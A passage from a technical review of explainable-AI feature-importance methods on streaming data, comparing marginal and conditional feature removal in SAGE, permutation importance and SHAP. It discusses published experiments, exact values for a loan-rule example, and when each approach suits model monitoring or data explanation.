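The adaptive trees may shorten this period because they delete the old reservoirs when they replace a branch. This helps only if the drift makes the tree's predictions worse for long enough. Using ten slots per leaf instead of 100 would reduce the mean age to 320 steps, but the replacement values would be less varied.

### Experiments with linked features

Muschalik and colleagues compared the two kinds of removal on an *agrawal* stream whose loan rule uses salary and age. They trained an adaptive random forest and ran iSAGE on it with each kind of removal. Commission, which the rule does not use, received a clear share of the importance under marginal removal but almost none under conditional removal, where salary and age shared the importance.

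Fumagalli and colleagues found the same contrast with iPFI on another *agrawal* rule. The forest had learned to use commission as well as salary. Replacing the commission with a random value therefore changed the forest's predictions, while using a value that fitted the salary made little difference.

Exact values for a perfect model of the salary-and-age rule help interpret these results. The marginal values come from earlier sections, the conditional values are new calculations, and the SAGE values use squared loss.

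| Feature | SAGE, marginal | SAGE, conditional | Permutation, marginal | Permutation, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.473 | 0.264 |
| Age | 0.085 | 0.102 | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| Commission | 0 | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect model's marginal score for commission is zero, so the clear score in the experiment came from the forest's use of that feature. Muschalik and colleagues explain the low conditional score by saying that salary makes commission redundant. That holds when salary is known, but in coalitions without salary, commission reveals whether the salary is above 75,000, which gives commission an exact conditional SAGE value of 8% of the total.

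Conditional permutation importance lowers the score for salary by 44%, even though the perfect model uses salary and ignores commission. The known commission restricts the replacement salary to the correct side of 75,000, so the replacement changes fewer decisions.

Fumagalli and colleagues also tested iSAGE on an artificial stream with four normally distributed features, where the target depended only on whether the first feature was positive. For the first 10,000 observations, all four features were identical. The model, a Hoeffding Adaptive Tree, began to split on the second feature after about 2,500 observations. Marginal removal gave that feature a high score, while conditional removal gave all four similar scores. After a drift made the features independent, the model had to use the first feature, and both methods gave it a high score.

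The test supports their conclusion that marginal removal reveals the model's structure more reliably. Their other conclusion, that conditional removal better reveals the causal structure of the classification function, goes too far. When the four features were identical, conditional removal correctly showed that they carried the same information. It did not identify the first one as the cause, and no method could have done so from those data.

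### The argument for marginal removal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal removal on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, however the features affect each other in the outside world. To measure an input's effect, one should set it to a value and let the other inputs vary as they normally do. Observing that value instead would also provide information about the other features. On this view, the removed features should stay linked to each other but not to the kept ones. Drawing all the removed features' values from one past observation in a geometric reservoir achieves this.

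The main example from Janzing and colleagues has two binary features that are always equal, with each value equally likely. The model returns the first feature and ignores the second. If both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. Marginal removal assigns the whole 0.5 to the first feature, while conditional removal assigns 0.25 to each. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider it a mistake to try to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates. Their objection concerns Shapley-based scores such as SAGE. Conditional iPFI always gives an ignored feature a score of zero, because changing its value never changes the output.

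### The argument for conditional removal

Marginal removal depends on how a model treats inputs that never occur. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that this can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute. They trained a neural network to predict income from census data, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores of the two networks were similar.

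A defender of marginal removal can reply that zero is correct, because the new network no longer uses the input for sex. It reaches the same predictions through related features. The marginal score would still mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the predictions depend on information about sex.

Another experiment by Frye and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They trained a model to detect outliers among observations with 20 features that normally agree. In the outliers, the first five features disagreed with the rest, so the correct explanation was known in advance. Marginal removal failed to rank those five highest in a quarter of cases when there was the least noise and in two-thirds when there was the most. Conditional removal failed much less often. Marginal removal replaced features at random, which created new disagreements that the model detected as outliers.

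The water-network experiment is similar because iSAGE used marginal removal there. Random replacements may break the usual pattern across the sensors even when no sensor is faulty. The faulty sensor still stood out in the published scores, but conditional removal would be worth testing.

Aas and colleagues argue that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. In their simulations, conditional estimators were closer to the exact conditional values once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues instead used a linear model's coefficients to define the correct scores in their simulations, which makes the marginal Shapley values correct by definition. Neither comparison can determine which definition is better, because each assumes one in order to measure accuracy. The outlier experiment is more informative because its correct answer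 comes from how the data were made.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise that sets the kept features as before, then averages only over inputs that a classifier labels realistic. Blöbaum and Minorics had co-written the defence of marginal removal, but they now accept the objection to unrealistic inputs. A program could apply the method with one geometric reservoir, instead of a tree for each feature, by discarding unrealistic combinations. But if two features are always equal, the only realistic replacement for one is the value of the other, so a copy that the model ignores would receive half the credit, as under conditional removal.

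### Explaining the model or the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on the purpose. The researchers trained a model on peer-to-peer loans to predict default, then set each applicant's features to their average values, starting with the most important. The predicted risk fell much faster when marginal scores determined the order. Marginal removal is therefore the better choice for applicants who want to know what would change the model's decision. The test somewhat favours marginal removal because it changes one input without adjusting related ones, whereas a real applicant whose salary rises may lose a commission at the same time.

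Chen and colleagues' other example uses the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depends on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional scores spread the credit across the group, and in this example they recovered more of the 40 genes. Chen and colleagues also found that the elastic net, another linear model, spreads the credit itself, so researchers can sometimes change the model instead of the removal method.

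They also show that giving credit to an unused feature can be useful. They trained a mortality model without body mass index, but conditional removal still gave that feature importance because it is related to waist circumference and other inputs. Conditional removal could likewise reveal that a lending model uses substitutes for a sensitive attribute its developers excluded.

### Recent work

The choice between marginal and conditional removal can have large practical effects. *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) explained a predicted house price with both methods. Marginal removal attributed a $97,000 reduction to the house's 1,360 square feet of floor area, while conditional removal attributed a $316,000 reduction.

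Researchers still disagree about whether conditional or marginal removal is the default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes conditional values as standard, whereas Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, notes that recent versions of TreeSHAP use marginal removal by default. Gnasso considers the dispute unsettled and treats the two scores as answers to different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes a similar view and recommends that every paper state which version it computes. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) is more critical of both. It warns that conditional removal can underrate important features and proposes a measure based on small local changes instead.

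Gnasso also provides confidence intervals for conditional SAGE values. The method removes the bias caused by using few inner draws by multiplying two independent errors, as does the correction suggested earlier for iSAGE. In a simulation with 500 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of runs. The simulation's five features were independent, so marginal and conditional removal would have given the same values.

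Conditional scores may also be more stable. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), pairs of runs on a diabetes dataset disagreed about the top feature in 5.2% and 5.8% of cases for two neural networks under conditional removal, compared with 7.1% and 9.0% under marginal removal. But the conditional estimator used 1,000 random samples and the marginal one used only 100 background observations, so the larger sample may explain the difference.

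People may find simpler methods easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version that draws each removed feature independently of the others. This produces even more unrealistic inputs than ordinary marginal removal. The tree-based method also draws features independently at the start of a stream, before its trees have made any splits.

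Marginal removal is the better default for monitoring a model on a stream, because it shows which inputs the model uses and its replacement values stay recent. If the features are strongly linked, running both versions is worthwhile. A high marginal score with a low conditional score, like that of commission in the forest, suggests that the model relies on a feature that others could replace. With iSAGE, the reverse pattern suggests that a feature is informative but that the model uses it little or only through substitutes. Running both versions of iPFI on *elec2* would take 17 model evaluations per observation instead of nine.
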